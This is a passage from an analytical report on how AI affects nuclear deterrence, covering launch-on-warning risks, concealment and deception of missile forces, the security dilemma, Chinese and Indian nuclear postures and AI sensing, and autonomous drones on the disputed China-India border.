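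Disappointment can then make people too distrustful while the technology keeps improving. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. A nuclear state that distrusted good warning software might miss a chance to use it to expose a false alarm. With more experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration. He adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in a warning centre, because it keeps officers checking.

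Not every technology goes through these periods. Horowitz gives the example of DVD players, which improved steadily without much hype. He thinks AI is most dangerous when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

A state's willingness to rely on unreliable technology depends on its confidence in its second strike. If it expects enough missiles to survive an attack, it gains little from a faster or automatic response and can wait for better technology. It may accept an unreliable system if it expects to lose its missiles or its leaders within minutes, because being unable to retaliate seems worse.

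Suppose an automated launch system has a one per cent chance each year of starting a war by mistake, but would deter half of the attacks a state would otherwise face. If leaders put the yearly chance of attack at 0.1 per cent, the system removes a risk of 0.05 per cent and adds a risk of one per cent, which is twenty times as large. If they put the chance of attack at three per cent, the system seems to remove a risk of 1.5 per cent and add only one per cent. Overconfident leaders might also think the error rate is 0.1 per cent, in which case they would accept the system if they put the yearly chance of attack above 0.2 per cent. Fear of attack and overconfidence in the system therefore combine to make leaders more likely to accept it.

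Horowitz adds that a state might fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. This fear could push it towards launch on warning or delegation. He also suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may prefer machines, which cannot refuse an order or join a coup.

### Testing the argument on the nuclear states

Horowitz acknowledges that it is too early to test his argument properly. The public record on the nine nuclear states is mixed.

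| State | What second-strike confidence alone would predict | Public evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Caution | All three have pledged to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions | Good, if the pledges hold |
| Russia | Caution, given its large and varied force | Perimeter, the Poseidon nuclear drone and interest in uncrewed bombers | Poor |
| China | More risk, given its history of vulnerability | Agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use | Unclear |
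| India | Some risk, given its smaller force | Only a civilian-led council can authorise nuclear use, and officials say little about AI in nuclear forces | Unclear |
| Pakistan | More risk | Little public information | Unknown |
| North Korea | More risk | A 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system | Fairly good |
| Israel | Depends on forces it does not acknowledge | Almost no public information | Unknown |

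North Korea's law is the clearest example of a state that doubts its second strike accepting more risk, but the law does not mention AI. Its use of "automatic" could mean that officers would follow a plan their leader had approved in advance.

Russia is the hardest case for the argument because it has a large missile force, yet has shown more public interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than any other state. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is reasonable, but conventional inferiority is a different cause from doubt about the second strike. Russian leaders might also be less confident than the size of their force suggests. But without separate evidence of what they believe, an analyst could explain any risky behaviour by assuming the state was afraid.

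China raises the same problem. If Wu is right that its leaders thought a small chance of retaliation was enough, they may have been confident despite having a vulnerable force. Their current position on AI is also unclear. The 2024 statement singled out nuclear weapons, but according to Saalman, a Chinese white paper of November 2025 called more generally for human control of "relevant weapons systems". The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts worry about AI threatening the survival of their nuclear forces but also see uses for it in nuclear command. Horowitz's argument would predict this combination of views, but these experts do not set China's launch procedures.

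States that are confident in their second strike also use AI. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. This does not refute Horowitz's prediction, which concerns dangerous uses. Testing it properly would require an agreed list of dangerous uses and evidence of which ones each state had adopted.

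It would also need a measure of each government's confidence from before it made those choices. Nine nuclear-armed states are too few to separate the effects of fear, conventional weakness, type of government and technical ability. Following one state over time would help. If a government automated more after losing confidence in its forces, and less after its forces became safer, the argument would be much stronger. Researchers could also give officers from several countries the same hypothetical crisis, tell some that 90 per cent of their missiles would survive and others that 10 per cent would, and compare the launch procedures they chose.

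### Geist's case for the side that hides

A state has less reason to take these risks if it can still hide its weapons. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI will help states hide them. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that more sensors will expose everything.

The data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. Analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore, and collecting more reports of doubtful quality cannot show whether that theory is right.

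The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different arrangements of enemy forces can fit the same sensor readings. If each of 100 reports could be true or false, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer checking a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years, and each extra doubtful report would double the time. Practical software takes shortcuts instead of checking every combination.

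Lin admits that these shortcuts may be good enough. Geist's result covers the worst case, but ordinary cases can be much easier, and an approximate answer can take far less computing. An attacker also needs only to find the nuclear weapons, not to understand the whole battlefield. The complexity argument is therefore weaker than the argument about bad data. The two arguments are connected, though, because the side hiding its missiles can use deception to make the attacker's problem harder.

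A state hiding its launchers has an advantage because it knows them and can test disguises against a simulation of the enemy's sensors, while the attacker has to guess which disguises it will face. In RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Marjory Blumenthal proposed using AI planners, which they called "fog of war machines", to plan the deception. They explained in War on the Rocks that a state could add the telltale flaws of fake signals to its real radio traffic, so that software built to reject fakes would reject the real signals too.

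Militaries are beginning to act on ideas like these. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) report that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to enemy AI. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026) recommend that the American military use AI for deception.

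Other analysts expect AI to help those searching for missile launchers more than those hiding them. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares tracking a launcher to car insurers' use of phone apps to learn customers' driving habits. Launcher crews, however, can leave their phones behind and use decoys. Bracken himself says that rivals soon copy or counter each advance.

A large lead in AI might give one side an advantage before its rival could respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such a lead could change the logic of mutual deterrence. There is a partial precedent in the Cold War, when the United States successfully tracked Soviet submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that this advantage was temporary and depended partly on geography. Geist's case is strongest when both sides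 have similar technology and time to adapt.

Deception also has to be partly public to deter. If decoys fool a rival into thinking it has found every launcher, it may attack and then suffer retaliation. A state can avoid this by announcing that it uses decoys but keeping secret which launchers are real, so that the rival knows it may not have found them all.

### How one side's precaution frightens the other

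In 1950, the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond. An article from Tsinghua CISS traces the problem to uncertainty about other states' intentions. Many nuclear precautions are also steps a state would take before attacking. A state may move launchers out of their garrisons to protect them or to fire them, and extra warheads can serve a first strike as well as a second.

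Chen and Zhu listed deception and attacks on the enemy's detection equipment as ways to protect retaliatory forces, but recognised that such measures could worsen the security dilemma. Some look more threatening than others. Fooling a satellite may go unnoticed, while destroying one could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

The dilemma also appears in policy advice. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (*The Impact of American Military AI on China–US Strategic Stability*), argue that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race more likely. They recommend that China greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces and also seek common rules. An American planner could cite the first recommendation to justify more American military AI.

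Launch on warning is a precaution that can backfire on the state that adopts it. Suppose East and West both need six hours to prepare their missiles, and each can see the other doing it. A missile takes 25 minutes to reach its target, detecting and assessing the launch takes five minutes, and sending an order to fire takes another five. After the first sign of preparation, each leader therefore has 6 hours and 15 minutes to decide whether to fire before the attack lands.

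East worries that it might not detect the preparations, so it adopts launch on warning. To fire in time, it has to keep its missiles ready at all times. West then loses its six hours of notice and copies East for fear of being caught unprepared.

| Situation | Time for East's leader to decide | Time for West's leader to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's missiles are ready | 6 hours 15 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |
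| East adopts launch on warning | 6 hours 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| West adopts it too | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| West moves missile submarines closer, cutting flight time to 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |

East wanted protection against a surprise attack, but it now has almost no time to check whether one is happening. Each side's safety now also depends on the other's warning system. If each system has a one per cent chance per year of causing a mistaken launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch by either side over 20 years is about 33 per cent.

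East could remove warheads from its missiles and store them separately, which would restore some of the six hours. West could see this happen, whereas it couldn't verify a promise to stop launching on warning. Kimball recommends that the major nuclear states move away from prompt retaliation. East is more likely to agree if decoys and hardened communications have already convinced it that enough missiles would survive an attack and that its orders would reach them.

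## What AI sensing does to the Chinese and Indian deterrents

Before their governments began keeping missiles ready to fire, Cold War leaders had hours to decide whether to launch. China and India still have some of that time because both appear to store most of their warheads away from their missiles. Better sensors could lead either country to keep its missiles ready to fire too. India has more reason to do so, since its force is smaller and it has fewer places from which its missiles can reach important Chinese targets.

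### The two forces in 2026

The table uses Kristensen and Korda's (2026) estimates of the Chinese and Indian arsenals as of January 2026, from *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | about 620 | about 190 |
| Warheads possibly deployed | about 34 | about 12 |
| Land-based launchers | 775, of which 343 are silos | 88 |
| Longest-range land missile | 13,000 km | over 5,000 km |
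| Aircraft with a nuclear role | 20 | 48 |
| Missile submarines | 6 | 3 |
| Range of missiles in service at sea | over 10,000 km | 700 km |
| Early-warning satellites | at least 3 | none known |

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, gives the same totals. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. Telangana Today's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026) reports the FAS estimate of 190 for India, including 30 for missiles still in production. The agreement adds little confidence because Kristensen is an author of all three estimates. Neither government publishes a count. The FAS researchers could match the Pentagon's estimate for China only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, and they are less confident in their figures for India than in those for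 China.

India's total also overstates what it could use against China. Forty of its 88 land-based launchers fire missiles with ranges of about 700 kilometres or less, which are suited to a war with Pakistan. Sixteen more fire the Agni-II, which could hit Chengdu but not Beijing from India's north-east. Only the Agni-III, Agni-IV and Agni-V, with 32 launchers and 48 warheads between them, could reach Beijing.

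Range also determines how much land a launcher can hide in. Beijing is about 2,600 kilometres from India's far north-east and 4,100 kilometres from the centre of the country. If the Agni-III's range is close to the listed 3,200 kilometres, its crews would have to fire at Beijing from the north-east, near the disputed border. The Agni-V could reach Beijing from most of India, but India has only eight launchers for it. China's DF-26 missile, with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can reach all of India from Chinese territory, and its intercontinental missiles can do so from anywhere in China.

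### Two pledges and the warheads in storage

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The Pioneer's *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* says India has pledged to use them only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. The article omits an exception in India's 2003 doctrine, which keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack on the country or its forces.

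AI-enabled sensing also raises the question of what either state would do if conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces. Taken literally, both states' no-first-use pledges rule out a nuclear response. But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately said China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons. China could also attack Indian launchers with conventional missiles without breaking its own pledge, and India would then have to break its pledge or risk losing the rest of its force.

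Neither country can verify the other's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but storing warheads separately is some evidence of sincerity, because a state planning a surprise attack would want them on its missiles. That evidence is getting weaker. Kristensen and Korda think China may have put warheads on a few missiles during exercises and on a submarine, and that India may have put about 12 warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols. They consider both estimates considerably uncertain.

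CAPSS (2026), a think tank in New Delhi, objects to how the media reported the Indian figure. It says deployment generally means that warheads are joined to missiles and ready for immediate use, and that reports often confuse this with normal operations. The yearbook's definition is looser and also includes warheads kept on bases with operational forces. But the objection is weaker for submarines, because a crew on patrol without warheads would have to return to port before it could retaliate.

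Storing warheads apart from their missiles reassures a rival, but it endangers a small force because an attacker can prevent retaliation by cutting the launchers off from their warheads as well as by destroying them. Suppose India kept the warheads for its 32 launchers that can reach Beijing in four depots, and China had a 90 per cent chance of sealing each depot. China would have about a 66 per cent chance of sealing all four. If India had already mounted the warheads and dispersed the launchers, a 90 per cent chance against each launcher would give China only a 3 per cent chance of destroying all 32. The number of depots is invented, and crews might be able to dig the warheads out. But a government that believed in odds like these would want its warheads on its missiles before a crisis began.

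India has started putting missiles in sealed canisters, which Kristensen and Korda take as a sign that it may join some warheads to their launchers in peacetime. No public evidence shows that India is doing this because it fears Chinese AI, and canisters also make missiles easier to move and quicker to fire.

### Is China moving to launch on warning?

The US Defense Department has assessed since 2022 that China is adopting an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. Launching on a correct warning is compatible with China's no-first-use pledge because the enemy has already fired, but if the warning is false, China would be using nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping the pledge.

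Much of the necessary equipment is in place or on its way. China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. According to the Pentagon, its satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars could then confirm the attack. If an Indian missile took 20 minutes to arrive, and an order to fire took five minutes to reach Chinese crews, Xi Jinping would have about 11 minutes to decide.

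Chinese forces have also practised firing quickly. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes a December 2024 test in which China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Crews would normally try to escape, but the commander ordered them to fire from where they stood. The published account didn't say whether the unit had a nuclear role.

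Kristensen and colleagues think this evidence could equally mean that China wants to disperse its forces and be able to fire quickly in a crisis, without planning to launch on warning of an attack. They examined images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading at the new silos, though the Pentagon says that more than 100 now hold missiles. Xi has also purged the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, so he may be reluctant to hand its officers nuclear warheads in peacetime.

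*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, similarly warns that American officials have filled gaps in the evidence with worst-case assumptions. It says China may have abandoned no first use, but that this is not necessarily the most likely possibility. China is clearly acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but the evidence that its leaders have decided to rely on it is much weaker.

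This posture could harm India even though China would adopt it mainly because of the United States. An infrared satellite can detect a missile rising from the Bay of Bengal but can't show whether an Indian or an American submarine fired it. India has no known early-warning satellites, so it would have to absorb an attack before responding. A satellite fault therefore can't cause India to fire by mistake, but its deterrent depends entirely on what survives the attack.

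### What Saalman found about AI in both forces

Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI lists systems in both countries that appear to use AI. She drew on official documents, technical journals, and media and industry reports, because neither government says much about AI in its nuclear forces. The middle column of the table gives the uses she lists, and the last column gives inferences about what those uses could mean for the other side's deterrent.

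| System | Reported use of AI | What it might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 satellites | Simulation and modelling | Faster searches of images of India |
| Chinese radars and early-warning aircraft or ground stations | Decision-making and awareness of the situation | Faster launch on warning, or fewer false alarms |
| Chinese DF-26 missiles and hypersonic gliders | Precision guidance and manoeuvring | More accurate strikes on launchers or bases |
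| Chinese GJ-11 stealth drone and underwater drones | Autonomy and swarming | Searches inside India or in the Indian Ocean |
| Indian Agni and Prithvi missiles | Management of production | Little effect on finding Chinese missiles |
| Indian Rafale fighters | Imagery and reconnaissance | Quicker identification of targets near the border |
| Indian Ghatak drone and underwater drones | Autonomy, surveillance, decoys and strikes | Limited searches, or protection of Indian submarines |

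The reported uses suggest that China has gone further than India in applying AI to finding and hitting targets. Saalman judges that India's advances in AI weapons are not strongly related to its nuclear forces, though they could become so. Official Indian releases focus on uncrewed systems for stopping border incursions, smuggling and terrorism. A Defence Ministry task force mentioned nuclear uses in 2018 but gave no details.

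The list is a better guide to what engineers are working on than to what either military can do. It includes the H-20, a Chinese bomber still in development. It also classes India's Akash as nuclear-capable, although Akash is an air-defence missile and Kristensen and Korda leave it out of India's nuclear forces. Nobody has published test results showing how often any of this software finds a missile launcher or mistakes a lorry for one.

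Command is the least documented part. According to a report that Saalman cites, nuclear orders would probably go straight from China's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units. She reasonably infers that AI would help the Rocket Force sort through warning data, but does not show that it already does. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems worldwide is still mostly limited to support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

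### Searching for missiles on land

In both countries, fixed sites are the easiest to find. *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, published by the New Delhi policy institute IMPRI, reproduces commercial satellite images of an underground complex near Morki that outside analysts consider a possible nuclear storage site. If civilians can find it, China almost certainly can. Software that monitors such sites daily could alert Chinese commanders when convoys start to leave.

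Once India's launchers disperse, China has to find long trucks on crowded roads in a country of about 3.3 million square kilometres. If China had a 97.5 per cent chance of destroying each of the 32 launchers that can reach Beijing, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of destroying them all. It could improve its odds by striking repeatedly with conventional weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 DF-26 missiles, while India has 88 nuclear launchers of all types. But China would still need a recent target position for every DF-26 it fired, and there is no public figure for how often its satellites photograph a given Indian road.

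India faces a much larger search. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres and has 132 mobile intercontinental launchers and 300 DF-26 launchers. Kristensen and colleagues used commercial images to give coordinates for many of the launchers' bases, and spotted about 24 DF-26 launchers exercising on a row of pads in March 2022. Indian analysts can buy similar images, which show where Chinese crews live and train. This helps before a war, but many of the launchers would move into tunnels in a crisis.

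Even perfect sensors would not let India disarm China. Destroying all 343 silos with one warhead each would take nearly twice India's arsenal, and China also has missiles on trucks and submarines. Some silos are probably empty, but India doesn't know which, so they work as decoys. India also has no known conventional force that could destroy the silos.

### Missiles with two roles

The DF-26 is the Chinese missile most likely to cause confusion in a war with India because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some sources say crews can swap the warhead even after loading the missile onto its truck. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, since a nuclear mission also needs special equipment and trained personnel. A brigade at Korla, in Xinjiang, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

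The yearbook assumes that about a third of the 300 DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role. If India could not tell the nuclear launchers from the others and destroyed ten in a conventional war, the chance that at least one was nuclear would be about 98 per cent. India also would not know what an incoming DF-26 was carrying until it landed.

India could also misread a Chinese attack, because some of its fighter-bombers and short-range missiles can carry nuclear weapons. *At a Crossroads?*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Dalton and Zhao, 2020), cites reports that Chinese strategists may be considering early missile strikes on Indian air bases. China might intend such a strike only to ground India's air force, but India could see it as the start of an attack on its deterrent. Better sensing makes that misreading more likely if it encourages China to strike sooner and hit more bases.

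### Searching for submarines

India's submarines should eventually make up for much of the weakness of its land force, but they can't yet do so against China. India may have deployed 12 warheads, enough to fully load INS *Arihant*, its first missile submarine. *Arihant*'s K-15 missiles have a range of 700 kilometres and could hit little more than the edges of south-western China from the Bay of Bengal. The K-4, with a range of 3,500 kilometres, still needs more tests, and Kristensen and Korda don't expect it to enter service until 2027.

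India commissioned its third missile submarine, INS *Aridhaman*, on 3 April 2026. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls three submarines a crucial threshold for continuous patrols, because each needs time for repairs and training. *Aridhaman* has eight missile tubes, twice as many as each of the first two. A fourth submarine should follow in 2027. But until the K-4 missile is ready, more frequent patrols will do little to deter China.

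The K-4's range will also limit where Indian crews can patrol. They could threaten Chengdu or Chongqing from almost anywhere in the Bay of Bengal, which covers roughly 2.2 million square kilometres. To threaten Beijing, they would have to stay in the north-eastern part of the bay, an area of about 250,000 square kilometres that includes shallow water and the coastal waters of Bangladesh and Myanmar.

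The search formula used earlier for submarines gives an estimate of this effect. In this example, each Chinese searcher sweeps a path ten kilometres wide at 15 km/h for ten days.

| Area the Indian submarine can use | One searcher | Five searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Bay of Bengal | 1.6% | 8% |
| Only the part within 3,500 km of Beijing | 13% | 51% |

These are the chances of detecting the submarine at least once, and China would then have to keep track of it. Its searchers would also operate close to Indian bases, ships and aircraft. Dalton and Zhao note that Chinese attack submarines already visit the Indian Ocean and that India may see them as a threat to its missile submarines. There is no public evidence of a working Chinese seabed array in the bay. Nor has anyone published reliable measurements of the Indian submarines' noise, which would determine the width of the path. A missile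 with a range of 5,000 kilometres would help India more than a modest reduction in noise, because its crews could then threaten Beijing from anywhere in the bay.

A single submarine carrying K-4 missiles on patrol could greatly strengthen India's deterrent. Suppose China had a 45 per cent chance of destroying every Indian land-based missile that could reach its main cities. Its threshold for striking first would then be nine per cent, as in the first section's game. If India also had one such submarine at sea with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, China's chance of disarming India would fall to 4.5 per cent, and its threshold would rise to about 48 per cent. This assumes that an order to fire could still reach the submarine.

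Chinese missile submarines have an easier task because they are based on Hainan Island and their missiles can reach all of India from the South China Sea. Their class, the Type 094, is comparatively noisy. In 2009, the US Office of Naval Intelligence ranked it as louder than Soviet missile submarines from the 1970s, though China has since tried to quieten the two newest submarines. AI sonar would work better against the Type 094 than against American submarines, but India would have to get its sensors into waters that China patrols heavily. Some Chinese strategists worry that India might send attack submarines there in a war. The United States and its allies are a far greater threat to the Type 094 because they have more submarines and better sensors close by.

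### How fear travels between four countries

China built its silo fields mainly to survive an American attack and get through American missile defences. Dalton and Zhao describe the effect on India as "decoupled deterrence", in which the stronger state arms against someone else, the weaker one responds, and the stronger one barely notices. The decoupling isn't complete, since Kristensen and colleagues include improvements in India's arsenal among the likely reasons for the new silos, but nobody suggests that India was the main reason.

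India has responded with longer-range missiles, submarines and the Agni-V, which can carry several warheads. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, reports that India's defence research agency is ready to begin full development of the Agni-VI, with a projected range of 10,000 to 12,000 kilometres. That is much more than India needs to reach any part of China. The centre presents the missile and the warheads at sea as a departure from India's earlier nuclear posture. Pakistan's stockpile has stayed at about 170 warheads, but the country is developing its own multiple-warhead missile and a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

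AI sensing could spread fear along this chain faster than new missiles do. If India builds satellites and software to search China for mobile launchers, it can also use them to search Pakistan. Pakistan has less than a tenth of China's land area and no missile submarines. A system that found only a small fraction of China's launchers might find most of Pakistan's, so Pakistan would have reason to disperse its weapons earlier in a crisis.

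Intelligence from allies could change the balance without either country launching a satellite. In 2020, India and the United States signed an agreement to share maps, satellite images and other geographical data. The United States has spent decades studying how to track Chinese launchers, so China has to consider whether India would receive the results. There is no public evidence that the United States gives India live positions of Chinese nuclear launchers, and it would have strong reasons not to, since sharing them could expose its methods and draw it into a nuclear war. China could similarly help Pakistan. In July 2025, the Indian general Rahul Singh said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting that May.

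Even a false belief about this sharing could be dangerous. If China thought India had American data, it might see an Indian strike on a missile base as part of an American plan.

### Can the calm last?

Dalton and Zhao reviewed a decade of Chinese writing and interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, researchers and military officers in late 2019. Most thought nuclear weapons had little to do with the dispute with India. One said India was "not on the radar screen". They expected China to stay at least ten years ahead in military technology and saw India's arsenal as a bid for prestige. They also thought the mountains would make it hard for a border war to grow, and that civilian leaders on both sides understood the danger.

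Some Indians are also unworried. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, has argued that deterrence between the two countries is stable and will probably remain so as both improve their forces. A good argument for this view is that if Indian leaders set as low a standard for deterrence as Wu thinks Chinese leaders did, a few surviving launchers would meet it. Nuclear weapons also played little part in the deadly border clash of June 2020.

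But Dalton and Zhao think Chinese experts are too relaxed about how the growing gap looks from India. In 2020, SIPRI estimated that China had about 320 warheads and India about 150, a ratio of roughly two to one. The ratio is now more than three to one. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Eastern Eye's *India has 190 nuclear warheads, potential to produce up to 225* reports the federation's estimate that India could produce up to 225. At those levels, the ratio would be more than four to one.

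The ratio matters less than it seems, because in 2020 China already had enough warheads to hit every Indian launcher, if it could find them. Since then, China has added hundreds of accurate DF-26 missiles that could attack Indian bases without nuclear warheads, and it is developing software that could help aim them. This gives India a reason to worry even if China bought every missile for a war with the United States. We can't tell from the interviews whether the calm will last, because they took place before the 2020 clash, included only Chinese experts, and measured opinions formed when China's arsenal was about half its present size. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a larger force could also make Chinese leaders calmer, because they would worry less about losing it.

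### Which side has more to fear

India has more to fear from Chinese sensing than China has from Indian sensing. This conclusion is fairly safe because it doesn't depend on how good either side's AI is. With equally good software, China would need to find a few dozen launchers to protect Beijing, while India would need to destroy hundreds of silos and trucks and has too few weapons to do it. China's deterrent is more exposed to the United States than to India.

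It is much less certain how far India's deterrent has weakened. To disarm India, China would need to know where India's warheads are, how quickly they can leave storage, and where the launchers go afterwards. India keeps this secret, and China does not disclose how much it has found out. No public evidence shows that China could disarm India today or that it is trying to. The danger is greatest before India's launchers leave their bases, when Chinese satellites have fixed places to watch and India has no long-range missile at sea.

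Regular patrols by submarines carrying the K-4 missile would make India considerably safer, if the submarines can stay hidden and receive orders. Evidence that Chinese crews were practising conventional strikes on Indian missile garrisons and warhead depots would be more worrying than another performance record for image-recognition software, because it would show that someone in Beijing had a use for the software.

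## Autonomous weapons on the China-India border

Any war between China and India would probably be over their border. They fought one there in 1962, and their soldiers still confront each other in the Himalayas, though they rarely use guns. Soldiers who meet on a disputed path can shout, push and wait for their officers to talk, but an armed drone has fewer ways to respond to an intruder without firing.

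### A border without an agreed line

India says the Line of Actual Control is 3,488 kilometres long, while China has given a figure of about 2,000. *China's Arunachal Gambit* (Roy Chowdhury, 2026) explains that the two countries have never agreed on its full course, despite many rounds of talks. In the east, India relies on the McMahon Line, a boundary that British India and the Tibetan government agreed in 1914. China rejects it and claims the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh as South Tibet. In several places, each army patrols up to where it thinks the line runs, so the patrols overlap.

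Soldiers can work with this vagueness, but an autonomous weapon guarding the border has to be programmed with coordinates. If India and China each programmed armed sentries with their own version of the line, each side's sentries would classify every patrol from the other side as an intruder in the strip between the two versions, and could open fire while working as designed.

China and India have agreed on several rules to keep patrols from fighting. Under a 1996 agreement, neither side may open fire within two kilometres of the line, or fly combat aircraft within ten kilometres of it without notice. A 2013 agreement forbids either side to tail the other's patrols where the two countries disagree about the line. Neither agreement mentions drones. The ban on firing also depends on knowing where the line is. If the two countries' versions of the line are five kilometres apart, the two-kilometre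 bands around each version leave a strip one kilometre wide in the middle that both countries claim and neither band covers.

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with fists, stones and clubs, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Dalton and Zhao call it the gravest confrontation between the two countries in fifty years, yet neither side broke the ban on using firearms. Afterwards, India reportedly changed its rules to let troops use firearms near the line. That September, soldiers fired warning shots, and each side blamed the other.

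### Talks and new face-offs

After the Galwan clash, China and India each sent tens of thousands of extra troops to the region. Their forward units later pulled back from one standoff site after another, and in October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrols at the last two, Depsang and Demchok. These pullbacks separated the soldiers who were closest to each other, but most of the reinforcements stayed in the region.

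Relations have since improved enough for the two governments to discuss delimitation, which means agreeing where the boundary runs. Open Magazine's *Beyond the LAC* (2026) reports that India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed it in Beijing in August. Xi Jinping visited India for a summit the following month.

The friction has nevertheless continued. The Week's *Amid reports of Chinese troop activity in Arunachal, India warns Beijing* (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports in August of Chinese troop movements in the Upper Subansiri district of Arunachal Pradesh. In October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, which guards India's side of the border, said that face-offs were "ongoing" at several places in the state, according to Mithun's *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal* (2026).

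India's foreign ministry said trouble arises when Chinese forces depart from established patrolling patterns. China's foreign ministry replied that Chinese patrols were normal and followed the two countries' agreements, according to *India's baseless patrol accusations against Chinese military* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Both ministries could be sincere, since a patrol that stays inside China's version of the line may cross India's version.

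IANS's *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently* (2026) reports that senior Indian and Chinese commanders held their first meetings of this kind on 6 and 7 September, at Wacha on the Indian side and then at Damai on the Chinese side, and that they had met again by late November.

### What each side has deployed

India's border police now have drone platoons in all their border units, according to *ITBP raises drone units to counter China, prepares for Galwan-like battles* (Senjo, 2026). They are also buying anti-drone systems, digging underground shelters, and training the whole force by the end of 2027 for clashes like the one at Galwan. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported in October that the Indian Army has ordered 225 first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, after successful tests at heights of up to 17,500 feet.

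Larger numbers may follow. In August, India's defence ministry asked companies for information about 2,715 cargo drones to supply high-altitude posts (Kumar, 2026, *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations*). Cargo drones are not weapons, and a request for information comes well before any order.

Some of India's drones may contain Chinese parts. Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026) reports that the trade body Drone Federation India counted 689 government tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or components, 580 of them from army units. The federation represents Indian manufacturers, who would gain from a ban, and its count covers tenders, not purchases. If an Indian drone with a Chinese radio strayed across the border, Indian officers would have to consider whether it had malfunctioned or someone had taken control of it.

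Less is publicly known about China's side. Satellite images have shown WZ-7 reconnaissance drones, and more recently GJ-11 stealth drones, at Shigatse air base in southern Tibet. Indian media reported in 2021 that China had sent small tracked robots armed with machine guns to Tibet, but China has not confirmed this. There is no public evidence that, on the border, either army has deployed weapons that select and attack people without an operator.

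The mountains give both armies a reason to want more autonomy. A ridge can block the radio link between a drone and its pilot, leaving the drone to follow stored instructions or crash. At 17,500 feet the air is also only about 58 per cent as dense as at sea level, so a drone needs roughly 30 per cent more power to hover. Its battery runs down sooner, which leaves the pilot less time over a target to identify it.

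In the best-documented drone incident on the border, an Indian surveillance drone crossed the line near Sikkim in December 2017 and crashed on the Chinese side. India said the operators had lost contact because of a technical fault and had alerted Chinese border troops. China accused India of violating its airspace, but the dispute went no further. In late 2022, Indian media reported that the air force had scrambled fighters two or three times because Chinese drones were approaching the line in Arunachal Pradesh. Soldiers brawled there, at Yangtse, that December, but no one died. People controlled the response each time, so these incidents are weak evidence about what armed autonomous patrols would do.

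### Uppal's three instabilities and a patrol in the fog

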